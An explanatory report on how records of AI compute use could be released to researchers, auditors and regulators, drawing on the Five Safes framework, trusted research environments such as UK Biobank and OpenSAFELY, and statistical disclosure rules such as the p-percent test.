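# Releasing Compute Records by Rule: The Five Safes, Trusted Research Environments and Tiered Access

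## What is a compute record, and who might need to see it?

Compute is the computing power that companies use to train and run AI models. In training, a model learns from a large body of data, and one complete training job is called a training run. Running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write code, is called inference. Both take place in data centres full of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). A site that trains leading models houses tens of thousands of these chips, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of how the firms that run such sites could help regulators.

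Engineers count compute in two units. A FLOP is one arithmetic step, and a chip-hour (or GPU-hour) is one chip running for one hour. Data centres bill by the chip-hour, and Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, pointed out that chip-hours convert into total operations:

FLOP = chip-hours × 3,600 × the chip's peak operations per second × the share of that peak actually reached

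Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, peaks at about 10^15 operations per second. A thousand of them running for 30 days make 720,000 chip-hours, which at 40% of peak comes to roughly 10^24 FLOP. Nobody needs to look inside the job to work this out. The same calculation at 100% of peak gives an upper limit on the size of any training run the customer could have done on those chips in that time.

A compute provider is a company that owns or rents out the data centres. Some AI developers, such as Google, own theirs, while others rent. In 2026 OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Heim and colleagues also apply the term to in-house data centres, because a developer could otherwise escape a rule by calling its usage internal. Few firms own chips on this scale, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists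 that concentration, and the fact that compute can be measured, among the reasons outsiders could check on it.

Data centres log what runs on them, at least for billing and repairs. A compute record is one entry in such a log that records who used which chips, for how long and for what kind of work. A regulator could use these records to learn who is building a powerful model, but so could a competitor, which is why access to them is contentious.

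### What the fields give away

In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) set out a detailed design for such a log. Each AI company would keep a database that accounts for all the compute it uses, with an entry for every workload. The entries below roughly follow the paper's invented examples. External inference means serving customers, internal inference means use by the company's own staff and AI agents, and a token is a fragment of text, usually a little shorter than a word.

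| Kind of work | User | Chip | GPU-hours | Model | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | mchen | GB200 | 96,000 | | train.py, web-mix-v9 |
| External inference | Customer's key, ending 7Qx2 | TPU v7 | 310 | m5 | 41 million tokens |
| External inference | Account 88213 | Trainium2 | 0.4 | m5-mini | 52,000 tokens |
| Internal inference | Internal key, ending a91f | H100 | 45 | m6-preview | 6.2 million tokens |
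| Monitoring for misuse | Safeguards team | H100 | 8 | misuse-clf-3 | 41 million tokens |
| Research and development | rlopez | GB200 | 12,400 | | evals.py, rl-envs-v2 |

On a research job, the user field identifies an employee, and a recruiter with a few months of entries could see which employees run the biggest experiments. On a customer's job, the field holds an account or an access key. Anyone who also has the account register can use these to list the customers and how much each one buys.

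The chip type indicates the supplier, since GB200 and H100 chips come from Nvidia, TPUs from Google and Trainium from Amazon. Companies guard this information closely. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, complained that Anthropic's share filing left out what it pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft individually, although more than 40% of its revenue comes through those three companies' marketplaces. The filing also omitted its contracts for computing power. Someone with a quarter's log entries could add up the hours by chip type, multiply by a plausible price and get a fair estimate of several of those payments.

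Every entry in Dean and Larsen's design also includes a time window, which, combined with the GPU-hours, shows how many chips the job used. If mchen's 96,000 GPU-hours fell within four days, the job used 1,000 chips at once; over forty days, it would have needed 100. A rival who sees a long run on a large number of chips can infer that a new model is coming and roughly when to expect it.

The model field can be just as revealing. In the sample, only someone inside the company uses m6-preview, so a reader learns that a successor to m5 exists before any announcement. For research jobs, the data field lists code and datasets. Even a file name like "rl-envs" suggests environments for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. For inference, the field holds only a token count.

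The sample omits some fields. One is the transcript of the user's messages and the model's replies, which the log would include unless the customer has an agreement that the company retains no such data. Transcripts are much more sensitive than the other fields because they expose the people who typed into the product, while the other fields mostly expose a company. Another omitted field marks whether a conversation is used for training. Research entries also identify the AI agent that started the job and any jobs or agents it started in turn, so a reader could estimate how much of the company's research is launched by AI agents.

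Lu (2025) argues in *Compute Monitoring* that the US government could probably require routine figures such as processing power and training time, but that forcing providers to open customers' encrypted data may amount to an unconstitutional search. A release rule, the written statement of who may receive which records and on what conditions, would therefore have to set permissions for each field in a record rather than for the log as a whole.

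### Providers as record keepers

Dean and Larsen's log belongs to the AI developer. Earlier proposals focused on the compute provider's log, which is less detailed. In 2023 Egan and Heim argued that providers should identify their large customers, as banks do, keep records and report high-risk cases to the US government. A year later, Heim and colleagues expanded the idea to four jobs a provider could do for regulators: keeping records, securing AI systems, verifying what customers say about their work and cutting off customers who break the rules.

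According to privacy policies and interviews with large and small providers, compute providers already collect customers' names, billing addresses, payment details and internet addresses. They also know which hardware a customer ordered and for how many hours, and they monitor power draw and the traffic between machines. Customers can fake much of the identity information but would find it hard to fake the hours they pay for. Providers typically cannot, by design, inspect a customer's code, training data or model.

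A provider often infers the "kind of work" in its records from the pattern of use. Heim and colleagues cite an experiment in which software sorted AI jobs by model architecture with 95% accuracy, in a dataset of more than 3,000 jobs. They doubt the result would hold in commercial data centres, because researchers had generated most of the data by running the jobs themselves, under tidier conditions than real customers create. An error rate of one in twenty may also be too high when an error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

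According to Heim and colleagues, governments could use the records to follow where AI development is heading, link accounts to real companies, and trace who was responsible after an incident. They suggest that in many cases the provider should hold the records and release them only under existing legal authority, such as a warrant. A government might want providers to report very large training runs without being asked. A US draft rule of January 2024 would have required such reports for some foreign customers' runs, but the next administration revoked the order behind it.

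Heim and colleagues rate record keeping as highly feasible, which seems right technically, since providers already do most of it. But when the provider and developer are the same firm or close partners, both gain from fast progress, and Heim and colleagues warn that they could collude on false reports. A customer can also split a job between several providers so that none of them sees the whole job.

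### Verified compute allocation disclosures

In the newer proposal, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) wants AI companies to report regularly how they divide their compute between uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers, and wants third-party auditors to verify the reports. Lifland treats the audit as essential and publication as desirable but optional. The aim is pacing, or deliberately delaying more capable AI. Lifland argues that a company can evade almost any limit on AI development by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored compute. Auditors therefore have to confirm that the company uses its visible compute as it claims and has no other compute.

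In Dean and Larsen's procedure, the company logs its workloads and converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalent hours. It then separates work that makes AI more capable from work that does not, and publishes the share of compute each receives, perhaps every two weeks. In their worked example, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research, 19% to serving customers and 2% to customer use that feeds back into training. Misuse monitoring and other research take 4% each, and 7% is idle. The company also describes about 30 randomly chosen non-capabilities research projects and lists any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve.

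Under this scheme, the company gives outsiders percentages and keeps the database itself private. This protects most of the information that the fields would reveal, but outsiders have to place a great deal of trust in how the company classifies its projects. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no crisp definition of capabilities work and that there are many edge cases. A company under pressure to report a low figure would have a strong incentive to classify a doubtful project as harmless.

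Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published voluntarily, includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute and a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor such figures.

### Who would ask, and what they would ask

Readers would use the records to answer very different questions, and few of them need to see individual entries. The right-hand column below is a judgement of the least each reader would need to see.

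| Recipient | Question | Least that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The public | How much compute trained each model? | One figure per model |
| Researchers | How fast is compute growing, and what is it used for? | Totals by period and kind of work |
| Auditors | Do the published shares match the log, and is the log complete? | The full log, read in place |
| Regulators | Has anyone passed a legal compute threshold without reporting it? | Totals per customer, then entries for the few above the line |
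| Investigators | Who ran this model, and on whose chips, when the incident happened? | Identified entries for a short period |
| Treaty partners | Is the other state keeping to the agreed limit? | A reliable yes or no |

Companies could answer the public's question without a custodian. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, argues that they know how much compute they used to train each model and could publish the figures right away. Competitors would read them too. Larsen and Dean (2026), in the blog post announcing *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, hope that a company that can prove it has slowed down will find others willing to follow.

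Researchers, meanwhile, have little information to work from. Epoch AI tracks OpenAI's capacity through the company's statements about electrical power: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch is not sure whether those figures include the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own products. A single total from the providers' logs could settle the question.

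In the United States, the regulator's row is largely hypothetical for now. Six companies signed a White House commitment to independent audits and internal controls in September 2026, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the result as self-regulation. Investigators may have a stronger claim to see compute records. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, report that the White House now insists companies notify it of security incidents and remedy the harm, and anyone following up such a notice would soon want to know which workloads ran on which machines.

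Treaty partners are in the hardest position because neither side would willingly show the other its logs. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues generally that whether states can reach an agreement may depend on whether each can tell that the others comply. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a system for rival states, which engineers could quickly fit to existing data centres. But David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims expertise, says in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools are not ready. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites.

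### Reading records and receiving them

An analyst can study records without possessing them. They work inside a secure computer system and take away a set of totals, and the holder can log each query and refuse the next one. Handing records over is a much bigger step, because once a regulator has a copy, the holder can no longer control what happens to it, and the company has to rely on the law and on the regulator's conduct. Most of the questions in the table can be answered without handing over a copy, but a prosecution will usually need one because the defence has to be able to examine the evidence.

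The purpose matters as well as the method. Researchers study patterns across companies without any company facing action as a result, whereas enforcers single out a company in order to act against it. Heim and colleagues rely on this difference when they recommend using aggregated, anonymous usage data to make policy and keeping detailed records confidential unless enforcement or a court case requires them. If records released for research could be quietly used as evidence in a prosecution, companies would have good reason to log as little as possible and to resist every study.

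Whether a request is for research or enforcement doesn't determine whether the records need to be analysed or handed over. An enforcement agency, for example, could have the holder search the records for training runs above a certain size and send it only the matches. Research that publishes only totals can still reveal a company's data. If only two companies contribute to a total, each can subtract its own figure to find the other's. Removing names also protects an AI developer far less than it protects a patient, because a health dataset may cover millions of patients, while only a small number of companies train the largest models.

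### Who could hold them

A government that held the records itself could act on them at once, but only its own rules would stop an intelligence agency or a tax office from using what a safety regulator collected, and foreign customers might take their business elsewhere. Leaving the records with the provider creates no new copy and keeps them with people who understand them. But each provider sees only its own part of a customer's work, and several of the largest develop AI themselves or have a stake in a company that does. An independent custodian, a body that holds records for others and decides under set rules who may see them, could combine the logs of many providers and would have no model to sell. It would also be a single attractive target for thieves and subject to court orders like anyone else, and it would need outside funding, which is a real difficulty. Stan (2026), in *California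 is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that the evaluation group METR investigated a hack of the model-sharing site Hugging Face using credits that OpenAI paid for.

A limited search of public sources in December 2026 found no independent custodian of compute records in operation, though one may exist. The nearest arrangements involve auditors, who would inspect records that the company still keeps. Anthropic plans to embed its outside evaluators, and California has passed a law, SB 813, to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028, as Stan also reports. Evidence on how custodians work in practice has to come from fields that already have them, mainly official statistics and health care.

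## What are the Five Safes?

The Five Safes is a framework that organisations use to decide who may work with confidential data and on what conditions. It splits the decision into safe projects, safe people, safe settings, safe data and safe outputs. Statistical offices, data archives and health bodies in many countries use it, and a few governments have put it into law.

The Five Safes began at the UK Office for National Statistics (ONS), whose board considered a plan in early 2003 to let academics analyse sensitive microdata (records of individual people or firms) inside a controlled computer system. According to *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework* (Green and Ritchie, 2023), the plan came with a four-part scheme covering projects, people, settings and outputs. ONS had added "safe data" by 2008 so that the scheme could also describe files it published openly. According to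 *Frameworks, principles and accreditation in modern data management* (Ritchie and Green, 2020), American versions often still have four parts because researchers there adopted the model in 2005. Statistics New Zealand suggested the name "Five Safes" around 2012.

In *Trust as foundation*, Green credits the Five Safes to Felix Ritchie, an economist at the University of the West of England. Ritchie also co-wrote the main replies to the framework's critics, so much of its published defence comes from its designer.

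The law changed more slowly than practice. A 1947 statute still governed access to the ONS's business records in 2002, and its drafters had assumed that the government collected such data only to publish totals. Researchers needed elaborate legal arrangements to use the records, and PhD students could not use them at all. A 2007 Act created a category of "approved researcher", and the Digital Economy Act 2017 set up separate accreditation for projects, people, settings and outputs. South Australia had written all five dimensions into a data-sharing law in 2016. Australia's federal government followed with the Data Availability and Transparency Act 2022, which calls them the data sharing principles.

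### Five questions

A custodian answers one main question under each heading. The table follows Green and Ritchie's version.

| Dimension | Main question | What the custodian looks at |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | Is this an appropriate use of the data? | Purpose, lawfulness, public benefit, what happens to the data afterwards |
| People | How far can the custodian trust the users? | Skills, training, likelihood of following procedures |
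| Settings | How much protection does the working environment give? | Storage, physical restrictions, whether the system blocks misuse and catches mistakes |
| Data | Is the level of detail appropriate? | Whether there is enough detail for the project, and no more |
| Outputs | Could the results reveal something confidential? | Outliers and other traces of individual records |

Felix Ritchie, in *The 'Five Safes'* (2017), describes the problem the headings were meant to solve. Statisticians steer discussions of data access towards data protection, IT staff want to specify the system first, and the people who collected the data worry about who will use it. Separate headings let each group work on its own part. A committee judging a project, for example, considers only whether the purpose is acceptable and assumes that suitable users and systems can be found. Somebody then has to look at all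 five answers together, because such assumptions may not hold. The training one group took for granted may not suit the system another group designed.

### Scales rather than pass marks

In the early 2010s, some organisations took the word "safe" to mean that an arrangement had to be safe under every heading. *Using the Five Safes*, a guide on the framework's website, calls the name misleading for this reason and says that the combination of controls is what counts. Each dimension is a scale, and a custodian can set one low if the others compensate. Green and Ritchie illustrate this with three versions of the same dataset.

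| Version | Projects | People | Settings | Outputs | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open data | None | None | None | None | Very high: full anonymisation |
| Licensed download | Some: online application | Some: licence | Some: online guidance | None | High: for example, little geographical detail |
| Secure research centre | High: a person reviews the application | High: compulsory training | High: isolated system | High: staff review every result | Minimal: names and other direct identifiers removed |

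Anyone can download open data for any purpose, so the custodian has to build all the protection into the file before publishing it. Licensed users have applied and accepted terms. The custodian has some confidence in their honesty but expects mistakes once the file is on their machines, so it still removes a good deal of detail. Users of a secure research centre can see almost everything because they work under supervision and staff check whatever they take out. Ritchie compares these options to restaurants, where a Michelin-starred kitchen and a greasy spoon differ in price, quality and speed but can both serve a good meal.

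It would be convenient to put numbers on these scales and add them up. Green and Ritchie argue that this cannot work, partly because the controls affect one another. A simple model with two dimensions would treat them as separate inputs:

safe use = f(people, setting)

In practice, how likely a user is to make a mistake depends on the system, and how well the system works depends on the user's training. With a vertical bar meaning "given", the relationship looks more like this:

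safe use = f(people | setting, setting | people)

Nobody knows the values that would go into either formula. Statistical software can calculate the risk of identifying someone in a dataset to many decimal places, but the result depends on what the analyst assumes about an attacker's motives, time and prior knowledge. The software also cannot estimate how likely an authorised user is to sell market-sensitive information. This limitation matters more for compute records than for most social surveys, because a competitor might pay well for the records.

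### Rules or principles

A custodian can enforce each dimension through rules or principles. In a rules-based system, the custodian specifies in advance what is and is not allowed. In a principles-based system, the custodian specifies the goal and the evidence that would show someone has met it, but leaves the method open. Green and Ritchie give an example of each for every dimension.

| Dimension | Rule | Principle |
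|---|---|---|
| Projects | The use appears on a list of valid uses | The applicant demonstrates specified benefits and addresses specified risks |
| People | Users meet a set standard, such as the criteria for civil service appointments | Users have appropriate training |
| Settings | The system follows the government's IT standard | The operator chooses a system and shows that it is sound, following ISO 27001, an international security standard |
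| Data | A clear boundary separates anonymised data from the rest | The detail suits the environment |
| Outputs | Every table meets a fixed threshold, such as a minimum number of people per cell | The threshold is a rule of thumb, with appeals for important results that demonstrably reveal nobody |

Rules are simple, and everyone can read them in advance. They work well when their terms are clear, as in the UK law that makes it a crime, with narrow exceptions, to try to re-identify people in anonymised data. Vague terms or changing technology make them work badly, and Green and Ritchie know of no statute that defines "anonymous" without ambiguity. Rules also encourage people to look for gaps. In Ritchie and Green's tax example, a detailed list of allowable deductions leads firms to look for loopholes and officials to rush to close them. Customers could similarly get around a compute threshold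 in a release rule by splitting their jobs.

A principle, such as allowing only expenses that relate to the business, leaves fewer loopholes but gives firms more reason to misdescribe what they did. It also depends heavily on the regulator's judgement and reputation. Applicants may not know whether they qualify until someone rules on their case, and those who are refused may suspect uneven treatment. To address this, regulators usually accredit people and systems beforehand, much as drivers must pass a test before they get a licence, which the authorities can later revoke. Accreditation and the consultation that a principles-based system needs both take staff and money.

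Australia has tried this on a national scale, with poor results. Green and Ritchie presented the 2022 Act as the most advanced combination of the Five Safes with principles-based regulation. The Department of Finance's *Statutory Review of the Data Availability and Transparency Act 2022* (2025) found that the Act had not achieved its objectives. By August 2024, agencies had used it to create one data asset, on disability. In an informal survey that June, 19 federal agencies reported more than 11,000 data-sharing agreements outside the Act, although some may have predated it. iTnews' *Government data sharing law falls flat* counted eight agreements registered under the Act. The commissioner who oversees the Act had about 40 staff and a budget of A$16.7 million for 2024–25.

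The review blames two features of the Act. The Act added so much prescriptive detail to the five principles that it was hard and costly to use. It also let agencies refuse any request for their data for any reason, and many already had procedures they preferred. The review recommends a law based more thoroughly on principles. But Australia's experience doesn't show whether principles work better than rules, because the Act combined heavy prescription with unlimited discretion to refuse, and either might have been enough to make it fail. The discretion may matter more for compute records, since an AI company has stronger reasons than a government department to withhold its data. In mid-2026 the government was still considering its response, and the Act will lapse on 1 April 2027 unless parliament amends it.

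### Whether purpose comes first

The framework has no official order of importance. Its advocates ask the data users they train to rank the dimensions, and over the years participants have made good arguments for each of the five. Statisticians traditionally put the data first, reasoning that if the records carry little risk, the other problems go away.

Ritchie and Tava, in *‘Five Safes’ or ‘One Plus Four Safes’?* (2020), argue that the project's purpose should come first. They changed their minds during the long public consultation on Australia's law, in which most of the worries about data sharing concerned purpose. People wanted to know who decides what is in the public interest, and what would stop data approved for one use from being passed on for another. Ritchie and Tava reason that there is no point in discussing training or computer systems if a project's designers cannot show that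 its likely benefits outweigh its costs and risks. They treat people, settings and outputs as ways of carrying out the decision about purpose, and would adjust the level of detail in the data last, once the rest is known.

This seems right as advice about where to begin, but it does not always hold. Sometimes the detail in a dataset is fixed before anyone proposes a use, and the other controls have to adapt to it. The benefits are also hard to estimate, as Ritchie and Tava admit. A strict test of purpose also has side effects. Ed Humpherson, who heads regulation at the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation, describes a researcher who wants to study wealth and health but does not yet know which variables matter. If approval covers only named variables, a researcher who guesses wrong has to apply again. Ritchie told him that this delay gives researchers a strong incentive to request as much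 data as possible at the start. Humpherson tentatively suggests approving "safe programmes", which would each cover a broad area of research. That would reduce the paperwork but make it harder to tell when someone had strayed from the approved purpose.

### Contextual integrity

*The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (Bailie and Gong, 2025) uses the theory of contextual integrity to explain why the purpose of a release affects whether it is acceptable, even when the same records are exposed. In this theory, privacy depends on whether a flow of information fits the legitimate norms of its setting. For instance, a patient expects a doctor to pass test results to a specialist, but not to an employer. The theory describes any flow by its sender, recipient, subjects, type of information and "transmission principle", the conditions under which the information moves.

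Bailie and Gong match these to the Five Safes by separating two flows of information. In the first, a statistical office gives detailed records to researchers. The office is the sender, the "people" are the recipients, and "data" covers the subjects and the type of information. In the second, results later go to the public. "Outputs" describes the information, and the sender may be the office, the researchers or both. "Projects" and "settings" are parts of the transmission principle.

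Custodians often accept more risk for a project of great public value. This makes sense as a judgement about whether the data flow is appropriate, but not as risk assessment, because a worthy purpose does nothing to prevent a leak. Bailie and Gong also suggest that offices, which now rely on experts and habit, could test such judgements by showing people short scenarios and asking which flows they find acceptable.

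The match is inexact. The Five Safes has no entry for the sender, because the office that releases the data also does the assessment. It does not cover earlier transfers, such as a tax authority passing records to the statistical office. It also treats "the public" as a single audience, although a researcher might share results only with a business lobby.

Bailie and Gong also assume that every data flow is statistical, meaning that the sender intends it to describe a population rather than the particular people or firms in the data. This limits how much carries over to compute records, because the assumption holds for research on them but not for enforcement. Australia's Act forbids sharing for enforcement or national security, and Ritchie notes that operational uses shift the emphasis among the controls. Most experience with the Five Safes therefore concerns research, so it is a weaker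 guide to releasing records to a regulator.

### The 2020 critique

Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts (2020), in *Not fit for Purpose*, reject the framework as a basis for releasing data. They wrote while Australia was drafting its federal law, and feared that officials would treat the framework as a checklist and share personal information they ought to protect.

One complaint is that the word "safe" suggests a state no real system can reach. Green and Ritchie call this a straw man because the dimensions are scales. Their reply is only partly fair, since Culnane and colleagues also describe safety as a position on a scale, and object that nobody has defined the scale or could apply it consistently across organisations. Green and Ritchie do not dispute that. They call the framework explicitly subjective and consider this a strength, because false precision would discourage people from weighing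 evidence. Bailie and Gong also accept that the framework has no yardsticks. Subjective judgement may work well enough when a statistical office and its researchers broadly trust each other, but it would leave an AI company and a regulator with far more to argue about in a dispute over a log.

Culnane and colleagues object on technical grounds that the framework gives a custodian no reason to prefer strong protection over weak. They contrast k-anonymity with differential privacy. K-anonymity makes each record look the same as at least k − 1 others on the traits that might identify someone, and researchers have repeatedly broken it. Differential privacy adds calibrated random noise to results, which mathematically guarantees that any one person's record makes little difference to what is published. A custodian could use either method, or neither, and declare the data safe. Green and Ritchie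 answer that differential privacy can prevent outputs from revealing confidential information, but that the right amount of noise depends on who is using the data and where. Bailie and Gong add that such methods cover only parts of "data" and "outputs" and cannot be used to judge whether a purpose is legitimate. Both points are sound, but neither answers the objection, because a custodian still needs to know which methods have failed and must learn that from outside the Five Safes. Differential privacy may also work poorly for compute records, because enough noise to hide one of a handful of large developers could make the total useless.

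The critics also say that the framework treats risk as fixed at the moment of release. A dataset approved as safe may become identifiable when another dataset appears that can be linked to it. Cryptographers, by contrast, rate a key as secure until a certain date against a certain kind of attacker. The Australian Computer Society made a related point when it proposed a "safe lifecycle" as one of several extra dimensions. Green and Ritchie think the existing headings have room for such concerns, and they teach data users to treat collection, processing and analysis as separate problems. A careful custodian could schedule a fresh assessment every year, but the objection stands because the framework doesn't require one.

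Culnane and colleagues argue that the Five Safes adds another set of vague tests to privacy statutes that already say when an organisation may disclose personal information, and that people would lose rights if officials used it in place of those statutes. When others proposed a "safe law" dimension, Green and Ritchie replied that lawfulness already belongs under "projects". The federal Act has since addressed much of the complaint in Australia because it leaves the Privacy Act in force, though it overrides many other laws that would block sharing. South Australia still has no general privacy statute to back up its version. Privacy law protects people, but much of what compute records reveal concerns companies, so contracts and trade secret law would have to protect that information.

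Culnane and colleagues' best-known argument is that a failure in one dimension can weaken the others. They compare the Five Safes to a house of cards, whereas supporters compare it to a graphic equaliser, on which an engineer turns one slider up to balance another. A dishonest user can submit an honest-looking project, photograph the screen of a remote system and ignore the terms of a licence, so misjudging a user weakens several other controls at once. Green and Ritchie agree that the dimensions depend on each other, as their own formula shows, and say that this is why a custodian must consider them jointly.

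The two sides are closer than their metaphors suggest. Whether one control can make up for another depends on the threat. An isolated system protects well against a careless user but much less against a determined one. Open data fits the equaliser metaphor poorly, because it relies entirely on anonymisation and has no other control if that fails. But the house of cards metaphor is also too strong, since even Culnane and colleagues find it hard to see how a badly chosen project could make its users less trustworthy.

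### What the framework leaves undecided

Green and Ritchie call the Five Safes "an empty structure, by design". They consider a UK government body's claim to be "Five Safes compliant" meaningless, because a custodian can answer all five questions badly. Ritchie also notes that the framework does not specify which research proposals an organisation should accept, or how much detail is safe in a given environment.

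The Five Safes also has no default for or against release, so two custodians could agree on every answer and still differ on whether to release the records. Ritchie prefers to start by assuming that data should be available and to treat confidentiality as a constraint, but he presents this as a separate doctrine that users of the Five Safes can reject. The Department of Finance review proposes that Australia write such a default into law, so that agencies normally agree to share and can refuse only in limited circumstances, subject to review. Because compute records are commercially sensitive, their custodian might reasonably refuse by default and name the events that would justify an exception.

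## How does a trusted research environment protect data, and how can it fail?

A trusted research environment is a secure computer system in which approved users analyse data they may not take out. The British government also calls it a secure data environment. Much of the published detail comes from British health research, where the records describe hundreds of thousands or millions of patients. A custodian of compute records could copy most of the procedure but would need different tests for which results are safe to release.

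### One project from application to export

Suppose an epidemiologist wants to know whether night shifts raise the risk of diabetes, and applies to UK Biobank, a charity that holds health data on about 500,000 volunteers. UK Biobank (2026) set out the steps in an annex to its Oversight Committee's report, published in June. The epidemiologist's university must have a record of health research and operate from a country that is not under UK, US or EU sanctions. Staff check the epidemiologist's background and screen both the epidemiologist and the university against sanctions lists. The epidemiologist then describes the research in the application, confirms that it serves the public interest and states which tier of data it needs. An access committee reviews the application with advice from an Oxford ethics centre, and sends some cases to an ethics committee or a group of participants.

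If the committee approves, the university signs a non-negotiable three-year contract that forbids passing the data to anyone else. The epidemiologist must take training, including a course on confidentiality. *The 5 principles that keep our volunteers’ data safe* describes similar checks at Our Future Health, another large volunteer study. An independent board reviews every project there, and staff vet the researchers, their organisations and the countries where both are based.

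Conflicts of interest would be the hardest part of this vetting for compute records. An economist who studies AI may consult for one of the companies in the log or later take a job there, whereas an epidemiologist doesn't compete with the patients in a dataset.

The epidemiologist next logs in to a cloud workspace and sees a row for each volunteer. UK Biobank has replaced names, addresses, birth dates and NHS numbers with a code, a step called pseudonymisation. It also withholds rare occupations and unedited clinical notes. On request, it gives a home location to within a one-kilometre square, or a ten-kilometre square where few people live. A custodian could make compute records less precise too, for instance by giving the week a job ran instead of the hour.

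Inside the workspace, the epidemiologist compares diabetes rates among night and day workers and produces tables. In most trusted research environments, the tables then go to an "airlock", a holding area where someone checks them for traces of individual records. Our Future Health has an airlock, and so does Genomics England, which holds patients' genetic data. Once the tables are approved, the epidemiologist can take them out and publish them.

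After that, UK Biobank requires annual reports, compares each publication with the approved plan and checks that the authors include the researchers registered on the project. These checks can reveal that a project has drifted from its purpose, but only after the work is done.

### Sending code to the records

The epidemiologist in this example could read individual records on screen. OpenSAFELY, a platform built by a University of Oxford team for analysing English family doctors' (GP) records, prevents this. The team treats pseudonymised records as if they could still identify people. Someone misusing a national set of records could find a celebrity's entire history by searching for publicly known facts, according to OpenSAFELY's technical summary.

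Researchers start with dummy data, which has the same structure as the real records but describes no real people. They write code to select the patients they need and to produce tables or graphs. Once the code finishes running on the dummy data, the software packages it and sends it to run automatically in the data centres of TPP and Optum, the companies that supply most GP record systems and already store the records. The researchers see only the results and error logs, inside a secure area that blocks very large files and certain file types.

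A public website shows each job, who requested it, what it does and when it ran. Researchers must also publish their code when they publish their results, or within 12 months of first running it on real records if they never finish. The code is safe to publish because they wrote it without seeing any patient's details. Outsiders can eventually read it and judge whether it matches the approved purpose, while most environments publish only a list of approved projects.

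*Summary of NHS OpenSAFELY data analytics service pilot directions 2025* (Gray, 2025) describes the same safeguards to the board of NHS England, which runs the service as a pilot until 31 March 2027. The British Medical Association, the Royal College of GPs and the privacy campaign group medConfidential had objected to earlier national schemes for GP data, but all three wrote to the health secretary in support of this one. The design requires more of its users, and newcomers work with an experienced partner, whose help is very intensive at first. The service also depends on the companies that hold the records. As of January 2026, researchers could not use Optum's data because Optum and NHS England had not agreed on funding.

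Much of this would suit compute records. Dean and Larsen's invented log entries are already a small set of dummy data. Researchers could write code against a larger invented log, and each compute provider could run it on its real one, so nobody would have to build a central copy. But code that runs separately at each provider can only add up totals. It cannot detect a customer who split a job between providers unless all the providers use the same customer identifier. A provider that develops AI also has an interest in what the code finds, whereas a GP software company gains little from the result of a diabetes study. Someone independent would therefore have to confirm that the provider ran the code on the complete log.

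A live public log of queries also works better for research than for enforcement, because it would show a company that a regulator was looking at its records. A custodian could publish enforcement queries after a delay instead.

### Checking the outputs

OpenSAFELY's researchers first check their own results, then fill in a form that explains what each file shows and how they have protected confidentiality. At least two trained checkers, who have passed an exam, independently mark each file as approved, approved subject to change, or rejected. No file leaves the environment until they approve it. The checkers handle most requests in under seven days.

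The simplest test is a minimum count, which blocks any figure based on too few people. If a table shows one diabetic night worker over 65 in a small town, the neighbours may know who it is. UK Biobank tells researchers to suppress very small numbers or round counts to a multiple of at least five. Totals have to come from the rounded or remaining figures, because otherwise a reader could recover a hidden number by subtraction. When public websites display UK Biobank statistics, every cell should include at least 100 participants.

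Minimum counts work well for patients because each patient adds one to the count, but companies contribute very unequal amounts. Suppose four firms use the following amounts of compute in a quarter, and a researcher wants to publish the total.

| Firm | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| A | 60 |
| B | 30 |
| C | 6 |
| D | 4 |
| Total | 100 |

A rule that requires at least three firms would allow the total to be released. Firm B could then subtract its own 30 million and learn that the other three used 70 million between them, so A used at most 70 million, which is within 17% of the true figure. If B also knows that C and D are small, it can guess that A's figure is somewhat below 70 million and get closer. Raising the minimum to five firms would block this table, but adding a fifth firm with a single chip-hour would allow its release again.

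Statistical offices that publish business data use the p-percent rule to deal with this. It tests how closely the second-largest contributor could estimate the largest:

remainder = total − largest − second largest

block the total if remainder < (p ÷ 100) × largest

The second-largest firm can estimate A's figure most closely because it can subtract the most from the total. Firm D would learn only that A used at most 96 million. The remainder here is 10 million, or 16.7% of A's figure, so whether the rule blocks the total depends on the value of p the custodian chooses. At p = 20, the remainder would have to be at least 12 million, so the total is blocked. At p = 15, it would have to be only 9 million, so the total can be released.

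Statistical offices usually keep the value of p secret. If B knew that p was 15, it could infer from the publication that the remainder was at least 15% of A's figure. A's use could then be no more than 70 million ÷ 1.15, or about 60.9 million, which is within 2% of the true figure. Keeping p secret is awkward for a custodian that is supposed to release records only under published rules. The release rule could state that a p-percent test applies and leave the value of p to a confidential annex, which an independent overseer can inspect.

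A checker also can't apply the p-percent rule from the table alone, because the rule requires the two largest contributions behind every total. OpenSAFELY's checkers don't see the raw records, which they don't need for checking a minimum count. For the p-percent rule, the software would have to calculate the two largest contributions and show them only to the checker.

The standard formula also assumes that the rival acts alone. If B and C rent their chips from the same provider, that provider knows both firms' hours. It can subtract their combined 36 million from the total and learn that A used at most 64 million, which is within 7% of A's actual use. A custodian of compute records would therefore have to treat everything one provider can see as if it belonged to a single contributor.

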